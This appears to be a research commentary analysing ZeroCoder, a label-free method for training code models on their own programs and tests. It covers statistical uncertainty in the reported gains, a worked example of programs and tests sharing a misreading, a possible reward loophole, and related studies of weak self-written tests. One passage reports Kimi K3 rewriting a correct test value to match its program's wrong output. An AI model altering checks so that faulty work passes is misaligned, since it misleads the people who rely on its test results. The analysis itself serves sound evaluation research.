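The table gives average scores on the programming benchmarks LiveCodeBench, APPS, CodeForces (contest problems), and MBPP (short Python tasks). The runs without labels used MaxPass, CodeT and two settings of B4.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.0% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| Program training only, tests written in advance | 17.1% | 29.6% | 31.1% |
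| Program training only, new tests each time | 16.6% | 30.3% | 32.9% |
| ZeroCoder, no labels (four runs) | 18.8–20.2% | 33.5–34.6% | 35.1–39.8% |
| ZeroCoder, ten labelled problems | 21.1% | 35.8% | 42.2% |
| Gold solutions and tests | 21.6% | 35.4% | 43.2% |

All twelve runs without labels improved on the starting model, which is good evidence that the method works. The size of the gain is less certain. The published percentages imply 1,144 test problems, of which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 454 before training. Its four runs without labels solved 4, 12, 22 and 51 more. The standard error is about 17 problems by the paired estimate, so only the largest gain is clearly more than chance. Someone without gold labels couldn't have known in advance which run would be best.

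The best run without labels gained 5.1 of the 8.5 points that gold training added for this model, but the four runs averaged only 2.2. Getting within a point of gold training required the ten labelled problems. Before every training step, the researchers tried 80 settings of B4 on those ten and kept the setting whose selected programs most often passed the gold tests. This corrected the rule's assumptions as the model changed. The ten problems also supplied some gold rewards, but runs with fixed rules scored only 35.0% to 37.4% with the same rewards, so most of the benefit probably came from adjusting the rule.

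In one of those comparisons, adding the gold rewards to one setting of B4 lowered the average from 39.8% to 37.1%. Correct labels for ten problems are unlikely to do harm, so differences of two or three points may be chance variation between runs. The one-point lead of gold training for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and its slight deficit for Qwen3-4B therefore mean little.

Training only on programs didn't help, and Fan and colleagues think this is because the tests became too weak as the programs improved. The falls for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B amount to only 12 and 13 problems. They look larger in the average because it gives the 60 hardest APPS problems as much weight as all 378 from MBPP. Those runs also rewarded a program only if it passed every test, so a single wrong test could deny the reward to every correct program. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this rule from that of not training the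 model to write tests.

With ten labelled problems, ZeroCoder raised the share of altered MBPP solutions that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's tests caught from 14.6% to 38.6%. The share of tests that the reference solution passed rose only from 69.1% to 74.1%, so about a quarter still checked for the wrong behaviour.

### When programs and tests share a mistake

Suppose a shop gives 10% off the part of a bill above $100, and the model has to write a program that calculates the amount due. On a bill of $200, the discount applies to $100, so the customer pays $190. Program A correctly returns $190. Programs B and C take 10% off the whole bill whenever it exceeds $100, so they return $180. Two of the three tests the model wrote contain the same misreading.

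| | $80 bill, expects $80 | $150 bill, expects $135 | $200 bill, expects $180 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (right) | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
| Program B (wrong) | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| Program C (wrong) | pass | pass | pass | 3 |

MaxPass and CodeT both select B and C, because these programs form the larger group and pass more tests. Training then makes the two wrong programs more likely and the right one less likely.

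The reward also ranks the tests in the wrong order. Suppose the tool makes four altered copies of B. One reverses the comparison with $100, one changes the discount to 20%, one divides where B multiplies, and one moves the threshold to $101. The two wrong tests each catch the first three copies and earn 1.75 at the start of training. The valid $80 test catches only the reversed comparison and earns 1.25. A correct test that expected $190 for a $200 bill would earn 1, because B fails it.

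That last reward may have a loophole. In the published formula, a test that every program fails gets no credit for agreement but full marks for catching altered copies. By the end of training, those marks are worth 1.5, more than a valid test earns if it catches less than a third of the copies. The loophole might explain why, in three of the four runs without labels, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's LiveCodeBench tests that reference solutions passed fell from 84.4% to between 68% and 75%. But the share rose to 91.3% in the fourth run, so the loophole can't be the only influence.

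Running tests can still do better than a majority vote. If the tests had expected $145 and $190 for the two larger bills, A would have passed all three and won, while a vote on the programs' outputs would still have chosen B and C. The benefit depends on the model making different mistakes in its tests than in its programs. Fan and colleagues trained for only 150 steps, so their results don't show whether ZeroCoder would avoid the collapse seen in longer training on majority votes.

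### How often self-written tests miss errors

Models repeat their mistakes more often if they can see the faulty program while writing the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When a model wrote tests after the faulty program in the same conversation, the tests found about 14% of the faults. When the model saw only the task description in a new conversation, its tests found 25%. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose programs that failed few of the benchmarks' own tests.

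The advantage of the tests written from the description alone seems to be that their expected results were more often correct, since they didn't trigger the faults more often. ZeroCoder has this advantage too, because the model writes its tests without seeing the programs, though it can still misread the problem the same way when writing both. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also suggests that expected results are the main difficulty. Even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, generated tests detected at most about 30% of faults.

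Passing self-written tests is weak evidence of correct code in longer projects as well. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to software in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the code also passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage, the hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% when the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% when they failed.

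Running a program provides reliable outside information about what it does. Execution reveals crashes, endless loops and inputs on which two programs differ, however confident the model is, but not what a program was meant to do. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Kimi K3, while writing a simulation of how a material deforms, changed a test that contained the correct stress. It replaced that value with a calculation that matched the program's wrong output. Running the test had shown that the program and the expected value disagreed, but not which was wrong.

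*CoSPlay* (2026), which improves programs and tests together while a model is answering, includes a step to break false agreement between them, but its evidence still comes from the model's own programs and tests. Information about the intended behaviour has to come from the problem statement or from someone who knows the answer. Sample outputs in contest problems provide some of it. ZeroCoder's model could have copied these outputs into its tests, so even the runs without labels may have used some correct outputs written by people. In the shop problem, a single sample with a bill above $100 would expose the misreading.
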